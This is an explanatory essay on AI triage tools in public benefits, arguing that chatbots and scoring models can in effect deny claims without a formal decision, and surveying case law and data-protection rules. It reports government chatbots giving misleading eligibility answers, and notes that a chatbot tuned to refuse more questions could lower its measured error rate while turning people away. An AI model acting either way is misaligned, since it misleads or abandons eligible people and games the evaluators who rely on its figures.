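# When AI triage in public services decides eligibility by turning people away

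## What triage systems do before a claim is decided

Triage in public services means sorting people who ask for help by need, likely eligibility or route before anyone decides their claim. Receptionists and caseworkers have long done this. Public bodies now give part of the work to software: questionnaires, chatbots, telephone bots and scoring models. Most are advisory systems, whose output is officially information or a suggestion and does not bind the applicant or the official.

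Suppose a woman whose working hours have fallen asks a benefits chatbot whether she qualifies for help with food costs. She types in her pay and the number of her children, the chatbot answers "probably not", and she closes the page. Because the agency has no record of a claim, it doesn't issue or count a refusal, and she receives no reasons and no decision she can appeal.

Suppose she was eligible. Then the chatbot gave her a wrong negative, which is an answer that tells an eligible person, or implies, that they are not eligible. If the answer also stopped her from applying when she otherwise would have, it deterred her. Wrong negatives and deterrence often occur together, but either can occur alone. An applicant may ignore a wrong negative and claim anyway, and an accurate but daunting list of documents can put someone off applying.

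Either way, she adds to non-take-up, which means eligible people not receiving a benefit, for whatever reason. Non-take-up also includes people who have never heard of the programme and people who know about it but would rather not ask, so it is hard to tell how much of it the chatbot causes. De facto gatekeeping is when a system settles in practice who receives a service without making a formal decision. A formal decision here means a recorded ruling on a claim, normally with reasons and a right of appeal.

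### The stages of a claim

Programmes differ in detail, but most claims follow roughly the same path, and an advisory system can act at almost any point along it.

| Stage | What happens | Where an advisory system can act | What the agency typically has on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A person asks whether help exists and where to get it | Chatbot or phone bot | Visit or call totals |
| Screening | Someone, or some tool, compares a few facts with the main rules | Screening tool or chatbot | Often nothing under a name |
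| Application | The person files a claim | Chatbot that explains the form | A dated claim |
| Verification | The agency checks identity, income and other facts | Score that orders cases or picks them for extra checks | Requests, replies, missed appointments |
| Decision | An official or an automated process rules on the claim | Suggestion shown to the official | A ruling, normally with reasons |
| Appeal | The claimant contests the ruling | Chatbot that explains the letter | The appeal and its result |

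The important distinction is between screening and application. Once a person has applied, the agency must resolve the claim, so even a bad outcome leaves a record. For example, an agency may refuse someone for missing an interview, not because it found them ineligible. Even if this procedural denial is unfair, the claimant can point to it, while the woman with the chatbot has no such record.

Misrouting, or sending a person to a programme, office or queue that cannot deal with their claim, is nearly as hard to trace. The first office may log a successful referral and the second an inquiry outside its remit, so neither records that an eligible person asked for help and did not get it.

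These practices predate software. Public administration scholars use "street-level bureaucracy" for the officials who deal directly with the public and whose routines shape how policy works in practice. "Administrative burden" is their term for the difficulty people have in learning about, complying with and enduring a claims process. An advisory system takes over some of the officials' routines and changes the burden, usually with the aim of reducing it. Some systems advise the official instead of the applicant, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence that should have led one to reject it. Checks for this bias often start with the override rate, the share of a system's suggestions that staff change.

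### Four kinds of advisory system

A screening tool is a short questionnaire or chatbot that predicts whether someone would qualify, without taking a claim. In a rule-based tool, programmers write the eligibility rules as a chain of conditions, and the user's answers determine the result. The same answers always give the same result, which makes the tool easy to check. Its weakness is that designers leave out some exceptions, because a questionnaire that included them all would be as long as the application form. For example, a benefit might have an income limit of $2,000 a month after childcare costs, while the tool asks only about pay. A mother who earns $2,300 and spends $500 on childcare has a countable income of $1,800 and qualifies, but the tool will classify her, and every parent in her position, as ineligible.

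Early government chatbots also worked by branching. The team behind USA.gov, the US government's public information site, described one named Sam in *Breaking into artificial intelligence* (2019). The team drew a flowchart of every response and path, then put the bot on three pages in February 2019. In a little over a month, Sam had more than 4,000 users, of whom 78% asked their question and got an answer. That figure measures whether people reached the end of a branch, so the mother in the example above would count as a success.

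Some chatbots use a language model instead of a flowchart. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write fluent replies to whatever a user types. In the usual design for government use, the system first searches a store of official pages for passages that seem to match the question, and the model then writes an answer from them. This handles ordinary speech far better than a fixed menu does, but it can also go wrong in more ways. The search may find the page with the income limit and miss the page with the childcare deduction, or the model may have both and combine them wrongly. Sometimes the user leaves out a fact that matters, and the system answers without asking for it. Two people with identical circumstances can get different answers because they worded their questions differently.

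Phone bots sort callers by turning speech into text and matching the words to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as "report a change" or "ask about a payment". The agency has tied each purpose to a queue, a recorded message or a link sent by text. If the match is weak, the bot asks again or, if the agency allows it, passes the call to a person. This sorting can affect who gets help even if the bot never mentions eligibility. A caller who says "my money stopped" might need to appeal, reapply or send in a missing document, and the queue she is put in determines which of these anyone suggests. If she hangs up, an agency that judges the bot by how many calls end without staff involvement will count the call as a success.

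Priority scoring happens out of the applicant's sight. A model or a simple table of points turns facts about a person into a score, which the agency uses to decide whom to deal with first or check more closely. In theory the score only sets the order, but when a service is scarce, the order can determine who gets it at all. If a housing office has 40 flats to let in a year and 900 households on its list, the household in 600th place may wait indefinitely without ever being refused.

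An algorithm that sets an entitlement outright is easier to challenge than one that ranks people on a waiting list. Arkansas used an algorithm to determine how much home care people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. Those residents could bring a loss to court because they already had care and it was cut, whereas someone placed low on a waiting list has much less to litigate.

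### Why agencies use them

A serious argument for these systems is that they could shorten queues. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that some British government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology believes a chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If that is right, callers who need a person would reach one sooner.

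The other argument for these tools is that benefit rules are complex. The rules for a single benefit can run to many pages, and the people who most need an answer may have little time to look for it. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, defended the government's chatbot on these grounds, giving the example of a parent trying to find out what childcare support they are entitled to. Many eligible people never learn that a programme exists, or assume that it is for somebody else. A tool that answers questions in plain words at any hour can lead some of them to apply.

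*Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*, published by Code for America, a non-profit that works on benefits delivery, makes the case for triage by comparing a chatbot to a doctor's waiting room, where simple questions get quick answers and acute ones move up to someone qualified. It adds the condition that users can always reach a real person, and acknowledges that people grow frustrated when a chatbot cannot handle a change in household income or a complicated eligibility question. Access to a person matters a good deal in those cases because they are also the ones in which a chatbot is most likely to wrongly tell someone they are ineligible.

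A fair judgement of an advisory system also has to compare it with what would have happened without it. The woman in the opening example might have reached a helpful caseworker, but she might equally have spent an hour on hold or never inquired at all.

### The systems in use by late 2026

In Britain the main example is GOV.UK Chat, an assistant inside the government's mobile app. Developers began building it in 2023 with the technology behind ChatGPT and later switched to Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. It launched fully in the app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users, or about one in a hundred UK adults. Users have to opt in to the assistant. Its answers draw on about 80,000 pages of guidance. Trendall reported that in trials with about 10,000 people, demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

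In *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), the Government Digital Service, which built the assistant, describes it as a "new experimental AI tool" and the whole app as a beta version. The government has also stressed that the assistant points users back to the original guidance and is not meant to give personalised advice, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). But the parent in the minister's example, who asks what childcare support she can get, is asking about herself, and she will probably take the reply as being about herself, regardless of any disclaimer. The tax expert Dan Neidle has already reported misleading answers on the eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare, although the Government Digital Service puts accuracy in its own tests at 90%.

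US states administer many of the benefits for people on low incomes, and several are working on AI tools for them. Some are introducing chatbots that answer eligibility questions from people on Medicaid, Axios found. Florida's legislature has put money in its 2027 budget for an AI system that checks whether a user is eligible for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Florida's plan is the closest of these to a screening tool in the strict sense.

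Part of the pressure to use AI comes from federal law. In 2027 Medicaid and SNAP will adopt stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that states are giving some of the resulting work to AI instead of staff. Each check sends people who already receive a benefit back through part of the claims process. If a state doubles the checks, it doubles the occasions on which recipients may ask a chatbot what they have to do, and a wrong answer can make them lose the benefit. Amanda Renteria, the chief executive of Code for America, advises states to watch for sharp drops in eligibility as a sign that a system needs correcting. That should help catch losses among existing recipients, but it is less likely to detect people who asked once and never applied.

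The largest addition is America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026) reported in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site and the General Services Administration runs it. The site opens on a chat box that uses the language models Grok and Gemini. In Google's announcement, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, Kelly (2026) writes of helping 100 million people reach federal services faster.

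Users can ask the site about benefits, deadlines and eligibility criteria, and its answers draw on more than 29,000 official sources. They can also upload a letter from an agency and ask questions about it. Oberoi (2026) noted in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that at launch the site could guide people through an application but could not file one, which is the step that would put a claim on record. So it covers inquiry and screening, with some help at the later stages.

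America.gov invites more personal detail than its British counterpart, promising better answers to users who are specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances". It also declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. When Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, but then listed methods that families typically use, which a user could reasonably take as advice.

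America.gov is due to offer forms, applications and renewals by early 2027, according to the site. On the day of the launch the president signed an order that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with it, Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*. According to Bureaucracy Times in *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), the order covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, defence and intelligence, and makes Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, the way into the site. In early November the design studio's top technology official described the Login.gov integration, which was still to come, as one of the biggest items in the site's second phase, FedScoop reported in *Next up for America.gov?* (2026).

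Sign-in affects whether anyone can reconstruct what an applicant was told. At launch, people could use America.gov without an account, and its privacy page stated that it saves no conversations. This protects users, but someone wrongly told in October 2026 that they were ineligible cannot get a copy of that answer from the government. Once people sign in and apply through the same site, the government could in principle match an eligibility question to the claim that followed, or see that none did. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that the order does not specify what logs the shared credential will create.

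## Setting the test: when advice has in effect decided a claim

A complete log of a chatbot's answers would still not show whether the chatbot was deciding claims. People ignore a good deal of advice, and some of the bad advice they follow does no lasting harm because an official corrects it. Advice has in effect decided a claim when it meets three conditions:

1. The output changes what the person, or the official handling the case, does next.
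2. The change ends the claim, or diverts it to somewhere that cannot deal with it.
3. No later step would normally catch what happened.

An American case from the 1970s met all three, though it involved no software. On 12 June 1974 a woman named Hansen asked a field representative of the Social Security Administration, the agency that runs federal pensions and disability benefits, whether she qualified for a benefit payable after a spouse's death. In a conversation of about 15 minutes, he wrongly told her that she did not, and she left without filing a claim. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the agency instructed staff in its handbook to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility. He did not do this, though it would have caught the mistake. Hansen learned in May 1975 that she was eligible, and applied. Because the law limited back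 payments to twelve months, she lost roughly eleven months of benefit.

Applying the condition about behaviour means asking what would have happened otherwise. A chatbot's answer makes no difference if the person had already decided not to claim, and neither does a low score if the caseworker would have closed the file anyway. Still, there is some reason to expect answers about eligibility to affect whether people claim. In a survey of 905 Dutch people, *Psychological barriers to take-up of healthcare and child support benefits* (2023) found that people's beliefs about whether they were eligible best explained whether they took up either benefit. Take-up may also partly explain those beliefs, since people who already receive a benefit know that they qualify.

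A claim can end without anyone telling the claimant they are ineligible. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) tested "Do I Qualify?", a screening site for public benefits in Pennsylvania. It directed households with members over 65 to the Health Insurance Marketplace, which does not handle Medicare, the federal health programme for that age group. A person who followed the advice would have applied in the wrong place.

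The word "normally" in the last condition excludes corrections that few people would reach. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, asked Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence needed for citizenship. The page explaining this was behind a further link that users had no obvious reason to open. Such a correction should count only for the users who find it. An appeal does not count if the person has no ruling to appeal.

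### Deciding and deciding wrongly

None of the conditions requires the tool to make mistakes. A screening tool that turned away only ineligible people would still be deciding, because those people would end up without a claim solely because of its answer. The agency could defend the results, but it could not truthfully say that the tool only provides information.

Agencies can easily confuse the two questions, for instance by citing a high accuracy rate as evidence that a tool is harmless advice. They may also have no good evidence of accuracy. Escher and Banovic point out that some tools promise confidentiality and erase what households enter, so nobody can later check how the tools performed on real users.

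In some cases no answer given in advance could be right or wrong. Blank and Osofsky imagine a permanent resident with a weak immune system who spends more than a year of the pandemic in a family cabin in Canada. The chatbot Emma's answer implies that so long an absence is a problem, and the resident may not try to return. But border officers have discretion and look at each case individually. If she stays in Canada, she loses the chance of a favourable judgement that only an officer could make. Emma's answer would be hard to call false, but it may in effect have decided her claim.

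### Counting the people wrongly turned away

The harm done by wrong answers is a separate quantity, which can be written as a product:

wrongful de facto denials = N × e × f × (a0 − a1) × p

The values in this example are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | People who consult the tool in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| e | Share of them who are eligible | 0.4 | 40,000 |
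| f | Share of the eligible who get a wrong negative or a misrouting | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| a0 − a1 | Share who would apply without that answer, minus the share who apply with it | 0.7 − 0.2 | 2,000 |
| p | Chance that an eligible person's application succeeds | 0.9 | 1,800 |

Of the 4,000 people who get a bad answer, 2,800 would have applied without it, but only 800 do. The bad answer therefore stops 2,000 people from applying, 1,800 of whom would have received the benefit. None of the 2,000 appears in the agency's count of refusals.

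An overall accuracy rate is not enough to work out f. Suppose the tool in the example is 90% accurate, the figure the Government Digital Service gives for GOV.UK Chat. Then 10,000 of its 100,000 users get a wrong answer. If every error tells an ineligible person to apply, f is zero. If every error wrongly turns away one of the 40,000 eligible people, f is 0.25 and the number of wrongful denials rises to 4,500.

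The least certain term is usually a0 − a1. Escher and Banovic acknowledge that the errors may not be a serious drawback if people apply despite a negative prediction, and they call for more study of how far screening tools filter people out. Both shares have to describe the people who got the bad answer, since they may be more or less determined than users in general. The shares also need a time limit, because Hansen eventually applied and a count with no deadline would record no harm to her.

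A low p can make a tool look better than it is. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes Missouri's call centre for food assistance, which was so congested that many applicants could not complete a compulsory interview. Nearly half of all refusals were procedural denials. If such conditions lowered p to 0.5 in the example, the formula would give 1,000 wrongful denials instead of 1,800. The other 800 people would still go without help, but because of later stages of the claim rather than the tool.

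The formula also leaves out the good a tool does. In the example, 36,000 eligible people get a correct answer. If that raises the share of them who apply from 70% to 75%, another 1,800 people apply and 1,620 receive the benefit. An agency might reasonably keep a tool with those results, since almost as many people gain as lose. But it would still owe a remedy to those who lose, because they are not the same people who gain.

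### Why safeguards should follow effect

The argument for giving advice some of the safeguards of a formal decision, such as reasons and a right of appeal, starts from their purpose. Officials make mistakes, and a person who loses a benefit through one needs a way to discover the mistake and have it corrected. Advice that meets the three conditions can cause the same loss. Hansen went without the money just as she would have after a written refusal. Error is also likely to be at least as common, because a screening tool works from a few unverified facts. Calling the output advisory reduces neither the loss nor the risk of error. If that loss and risk justify the safeguards, an agency that owes them after a refusal owes something comparable after the advice.

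The premise most open to dispute is that loss and error alone justify a right of appeal. One could argue that people have this right because the state has exercised authority over them, and that a chatbot whose answers bind nobody has exercised none. The difference is real, but it mostly protects the agency. Blank and Osofsky explain that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, is not bound by what its online Interactive Tax Assistant tells people. A taxpayer who claims a deduction on its advice may later have to pay the tax, and possibly a penalty. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, they report from interviews that the officials responsible for such systems tended to believe that the output was not "law". Blank and Osofsky argue that users should have some legal protection when these systems mislead them.

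Congress has accepted the argument for one kind of advice. In 1989 it created a remedy for people who failed to apply for Social Security because of official misinformation (Federal Register, 1994). The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of a widow who asks about a benefit at 60. An employee tells her that she must wait until she is 62, so she leaves without applying. When she returns two years later and learns the truth, the agency can treat her as having applied at 60. The remedy depends on whether the misinformation caused her not to file, even though nobody made a decision. It is hard to use, however, because the claimant must prove that the misinformation was the reason, and her own word is not enough. The misinformation must also have come from an employee, so it is doubtful whether someone misled by a chatbot would qualify.

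US credit regulation has moved the other way. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law against discrimination in lending also forbids lenders to discourage people from applying. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed that ban, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and not on statements that merely create a negative impression, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Intent belongs in discrimination law, but as a general standard for advice it would exempt almost every system discussed here, because a faulty chatbot turns people away without anyone meaning it to. In Missouri, people who could not get through by telephone were rejected, although nobody had written a rule to reject them. Daw and colleagues call this "emergent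 arbitrariness", and a federal court found that it violated applicants' right to a fair procedure.

Another objection is that the person chose freely. The majority in Hansen's case took roughly this view, reasoning that the official had not caused her to do, or fail to do, anything that she could not correct at any time. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that such advice is "inevitably accorded great weight by applicants" who know nothing of the intricacies of the law. Marshall's argument is stronger, because Hansen would have needed to know the rule she had gone to the office to ask about to see that anything needed correcting. Eyal and Herlitz (2020), in *Symposium*, use concert tickets to illustrate how people sort themselves: anyone may attend, and the price leads some to stay away. Staying away is a free choice if the advertised price is correct, but someone who stays home because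 the box office wrongly said the concert was sold out has not made that choice.

The majority also worried that, with the agency's staff answering countless oral questions, every slip could become a claim on public money. This is a reason to limit the remedy, but a weaker reason not to keep records. Writing up each conversation would have been a heavy burden for a field office in 1974, whereas a chatbot's answers are already text. Saving a copy and providing an easy route to a formal ruling would cost far less than giving every user a hearing.

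All information influences people, so a test that treated every influence as a decision would be useless. The other two conditions prevent this. A reminder that applications close on Friday changes what people do, but it encourages them to apply. A mistaken estimate of how much someone will receive may change their plans without ending their claim, and the formal decision will correct the estimate.

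The strongest practical defence of screening is that good advice spares ineligible people a wasted claim. Escher and Banovic accept that a false "yes" does harm, because it puts people through a stressful and invasive process that ends in a refusal. They still think a tool should arguably be over-inclusive, because needless paperwork harms a household less than losing food, housing or medical care. In the example above, 60,000 of the 100,000 users are ineligible. Suppose the tool saves 12,000 of them a claim that would have taken three hours each. That is 36,000 hours saved, or 20 hours for each of the 1,800 people who wrongly lose a benefit. The agency saves time too, but if the benefit is a year of food assistance, that saving would have to be very large to justify the losses.

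### Whether hassle can direct aid to those who need it most

Some economists would question whether deterrence is always a harm. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) makes the classic argument. It defines an ordeal as a burden that a person must bear to qualify for help and that is of no use to anyone in itself. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit, another would gain 10, and applying would reduce either person's wellbeing by 11. The first applies, for a net gain of 89, while the second stays away because applying would mean a net loss of 1. The government has directed the money to the person who values it more without finding out who that is.

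Nichols and Zeckhauser derive this from a more general result, which they illustrate with two people, one able to earn twice as much per unit of effort as the other. The government can see incomes but not abilities, so the high earner can pass as poor by working less. If the low earner may work as much as he likes, the government can transfer only 1.25 units before the high earner gains by pretending. If recipients may earn no more than 3.6 units, less than the low earner would choose, the high earner gains less by pretending. The transfer can then rise to 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off despite the restriction.

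The result depends on the restriction burdening impostors substantially more than the intended recipients, as Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves state. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, argue that it often does the opposite. Poverty, illness and ageing make people more likely to need help, but also weaken their ability to plan, remember and persevere, which applying requires. In the example, if the person who would gain 100 units were ill and faced a burden of 110 in applying, while the healthy person who would gain 10 faced a burden of only 5, only the healthy person would apply.

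*Mental Health and the Targeting of Social Assistance* (Naik, 2025) quantifies this with Dutch administrative data. It estimates that people with poor mental health need social assistance twice as much as others on the same income, but find the barriers 64% more burdensome. When a reform made the benefit harder to get, their entry into the programme fell by 10% relative to that of people with good mental health. The estimates of need and burden, unlike the fall in entry, rest on the assumption that people's choices reflect what the benefit is worth to them, which is debatable for people who may misjudge its worth.

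Eyal and Herlitz cite randomised trials in development economics in which ordeals improved targeting, but *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) shows that in theory they can either improve or worsen it. An hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost earnings, but it may be a greater hardship for a poor one. An agency that relies on hassle to sort applicants therefore needs evidence about its own applicants.

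Even where ordeals work, they do not justify wrong negatives. An ordeal sorts people because each person weighs its burden against the benefit they expect. If a chatbot tells two people they are ineligible, both expect nothing, even if the benefit would be worth 100 units to one and 10 to the other. Those who apply anyway are likely to be the people confident or knowledgeable enough to doubt the answer, and they may not be the people in greatest need.

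### Hard cases

A leaflet can turn people away. If it gives an income limit but omits the deduction for childcare, some eligible parents will not claim, and no later step will catch the mistake. The test therefore does not exempt leaflets, though most will have a much weaker effect than a chatbot because they state a general rule and leave readers to apply it to themselves. The Social Security Administration is stricter. It does not accept general pamphlets as satisfactory proof of misinformation, and requires the misinformation to have come in reply to a specific request. A tool that collects the user's facts gives that kind of specific reply. The IRS describes its assistant as giving answers "specific to your individual circumstances", and a person who has answered questions about herself has good reason to believe the result.

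An accurate screener is a gatekeeper that does no measurable harm while it stays accurate, because if f is zero, so is the number of wrongful denials. The agency still has to keep checking, since a change in eligibility rules can make an accurate tool inaccurate. Escher and Banovic suggest repeating an audit each year after the US government issues new poverty guidelines.

A chatbot that declines to answer is harder to classify. If it says that it cannot judge eligibility and links to the application form, the claim is still open, and someone who follows the link will get a proper ruling. If it says only that it cannot help with that question, some users will take this as a "no" and leave. The current formula would miss them because they received neither a wrong negative nor a misrouting. An evaluator should therefore treat refusals as a separate group and compare how many of those users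 apply with how many would have applied otherwise. Without that check, a developer could reduce f by making the chatbot refuse more questions, without helping the people asking.

A priority list for scarce housing meets the test for some households and not others. In the earlier example of 40 flats and 900 households, the score decides who gets a home if officials follow it and nobody reviews the ranking. The objection about free choice does not apply because this is what Eyal and Herlitz call direct rationing, in which the distributor, not the applicant, determines who receives the good.

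The formula does not fit this case either. The households have already applied, and mistakes do not change the number of flats, so each household wrongly passed over loses its place to another. The relevant measure is the number of households that belonged in the top 40 under the housing office's own rules but were ranked lower. A household ranked 45th instead of 35th loses a home, but errors far down the list, such as ranking a household 650th instead of 600th, do not affect who gets a flat that year.

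## Checking whether the law treats the step as a decision

An advisory system can meet all three conditions of the test and still legally count as only information, which leaves the person affected without the rights that usually come with a decision. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the output is legally a decision, whether the tool belongs to a more strictly regulated class, whether any rule governs the advice itself, and who bears the loss when the advice is wrong. The answers below describe the law as of December 2026.

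Two earlier examples help to test each rule. In one, a woman asked a benefits chatbot about food costs and closed the page when it answered "probably not". In the other, a housing office's score ranked a household too low to get a flat. An official acted on the household's score, but only the woman herself acted on the chatbot's answer, and much of the law depends on that difference.

### Whether a score or answer is itself a decision

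**European Union.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on what counts as such a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

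A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions, which is the defence a public body would also use for an advisory system.

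For Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, the court said, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but because Article 22 extends to acts that merely affect someone significantly, the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the effect, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court held that calculating the score was already a decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

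The court also pointed out that, under the opposite answer, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, and the prohibition applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by a law that contains suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need such a law. The safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express one's view and contest the decision.

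The household on the housing list has a good argument under this ruling if officials follow the ranking almost every time. Its case differs in one respect, because the housing office both calculates the score and acts on it. The office therefore can't claim not to know how its own model works, and the gap that worried the court is smaller. This difference helps the office little, because if the score is not the decision, the allocation is, and an official who always follows the score adds hardly any human judgement to it. The ruling sets no threshold for drawing strongly on a score, though "almost all cases" was enough. An office whose staff change a third of the rankings would be in a much better position than one whose staff change one in a hundred.

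It is unclear whether the ruling helps the woman with the chatbot, because the court relied on a third party acting on the score and her case has none. An agency would argue that she remained free to apply. Her lawyer could answer that Article 22 is about how an act affects a person and does not specify who must cause the effect. She also faces a wider gap in protection than OQ, who at least had a refusal from a bank. Her argument is respectable, but the judgment does not decide it, and an evaluator should not assume that a court would accept it.

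The GDPR covers only personal data, so it may not apply at all to a tool that asks for her pay and number of children but takes no name and keeps nothing. The design that best protects her privacy could therefore also remove her right to contest the answer. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, so anyone relying on SCHUFA should check the version in force.

**United Kingdom.** Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency may now automate most significant decisions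 if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. An agency cannot base a significant decision even partly on such data without meaningful human involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or the agency has a substantial public interest as well as a contractual or legal ground. A tool that assesses disability benefit claims would have to meet this standard, as would a housing score that gives points for medical need.

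The Act does not define "decision" either. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines it broadly as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions taken or engage a person's rights. The chatbot's "Probably not" fits that description. Whether it has a significant effect is harder to settle. The ICO considers refusing someone a benefit a legal effect, but the chatbot has not refused the woman anything, so she would have to show a similarly significant effect.

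The draft partly supports her. It counts an equivalent impact on a person's behaviour or choices, and one of its examples is an online game that profiles children and offers them personalised rewards to keep them playing. The game has its effect entirely through what the child chooses to do. If that can qualify, it is hard to see why leading an eligible parent to give up a claim for food assistance could not. The agency's best reply is that the game is designed to manipulate children while the chatbot misleads by accident, but the Act's definition depends on effect and does not require intent.

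The law may still not treat a rule-based screening tool as making a decision. The ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a payment terminal that accepts some cards and rejects others. A British agency could say that the questionnaire that turned the mother away, because it did not ask about childcare costs, only applied a rule its programmers had set. A language model that reached the same wrong answer by weighing her circumstances would be more likely to count as making a decision. The harm to her is the same in both cases, so the distinction is a poor guide to where safeguards are needed.

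The household on the housing list has a stronger argument that the law treats the step as a decision. *What is ADM?* (2026), another part of the ICO's draft, describes a hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories by predicted risk. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though the hospital has refused nobody. A score that sorts people by housing need does much the same thing.

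Much then depends on what officials do with the score. For their involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects them to review each person's decision before it takes effect, and to have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either.

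The same tool can therefore be advisory for some people and decisive for others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts a manager who weighs up a successful job candidate's score, profile and answers with one who rejects a candidate with a click because of a low score. A housing office that examines the top 60 files closely and never opens the rest would have the same problem. It could truthfully report that staff review every allocation, even though nobody had reviewed the households it passed over.

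These points come from a draft, on which the ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. In a report on online advertising dated 13 November, it still described its work on automated decision-making and a code of practice as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can also make regulations declaring what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. A government could use that power to bring eligibility chatbots within the rules or to exclude them.

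**Australia.** Australian law has gone furthest in the other direction. The Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a taxpayer who owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter stated that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if it was paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and waived only a very small part of the interest.

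Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that payment would settle the whole debt, and that the result might seem unfair. The Tax Institute (2018) records that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

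Under this approach, the chatbot's answer to the woman is not a decision, because no official considered her circumstances. The approach also creates a bad incentive, since agencies are safer from review when they give a case less human thought. Justice Kerr warned in dissent that expecting a mental process before every decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", as agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the act was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision.

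Even Kerr's test might not help her. He was considering a letter from an officer with authority to waive the interest, and he contrasted it with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which everyone could safely ignore. A chatbot with no power to rule on claims is legally closer to the dog catcher, but many people will believe a government chatbot, unlike a dog catcher demanding tax.

The majority left some room for other outcomes, saying that their account of a decision was general and might not suit every issue. Kerr noted that some Australian statutes already make a computer's output the agency's own decision. The majority also discussed an earlier case in which two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one permit, the local council had implicitly refused the other, even without considering it separately. A household could try to argue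 that giving a flat to someone else refused its own application. The analogy is imperfect, because the household stays on the list and might get the next flat, but it is stronger the further down the list the household is. Australia's reforms after Robodebt, its unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, could change this position.

### Whether the tool counts as high-risk

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act instead protects people by regulating the system before anyone uses it, so they do not have to prove that a particular answer was a decision. Point 5(a) of Annex III lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or others on their behalf, use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services.

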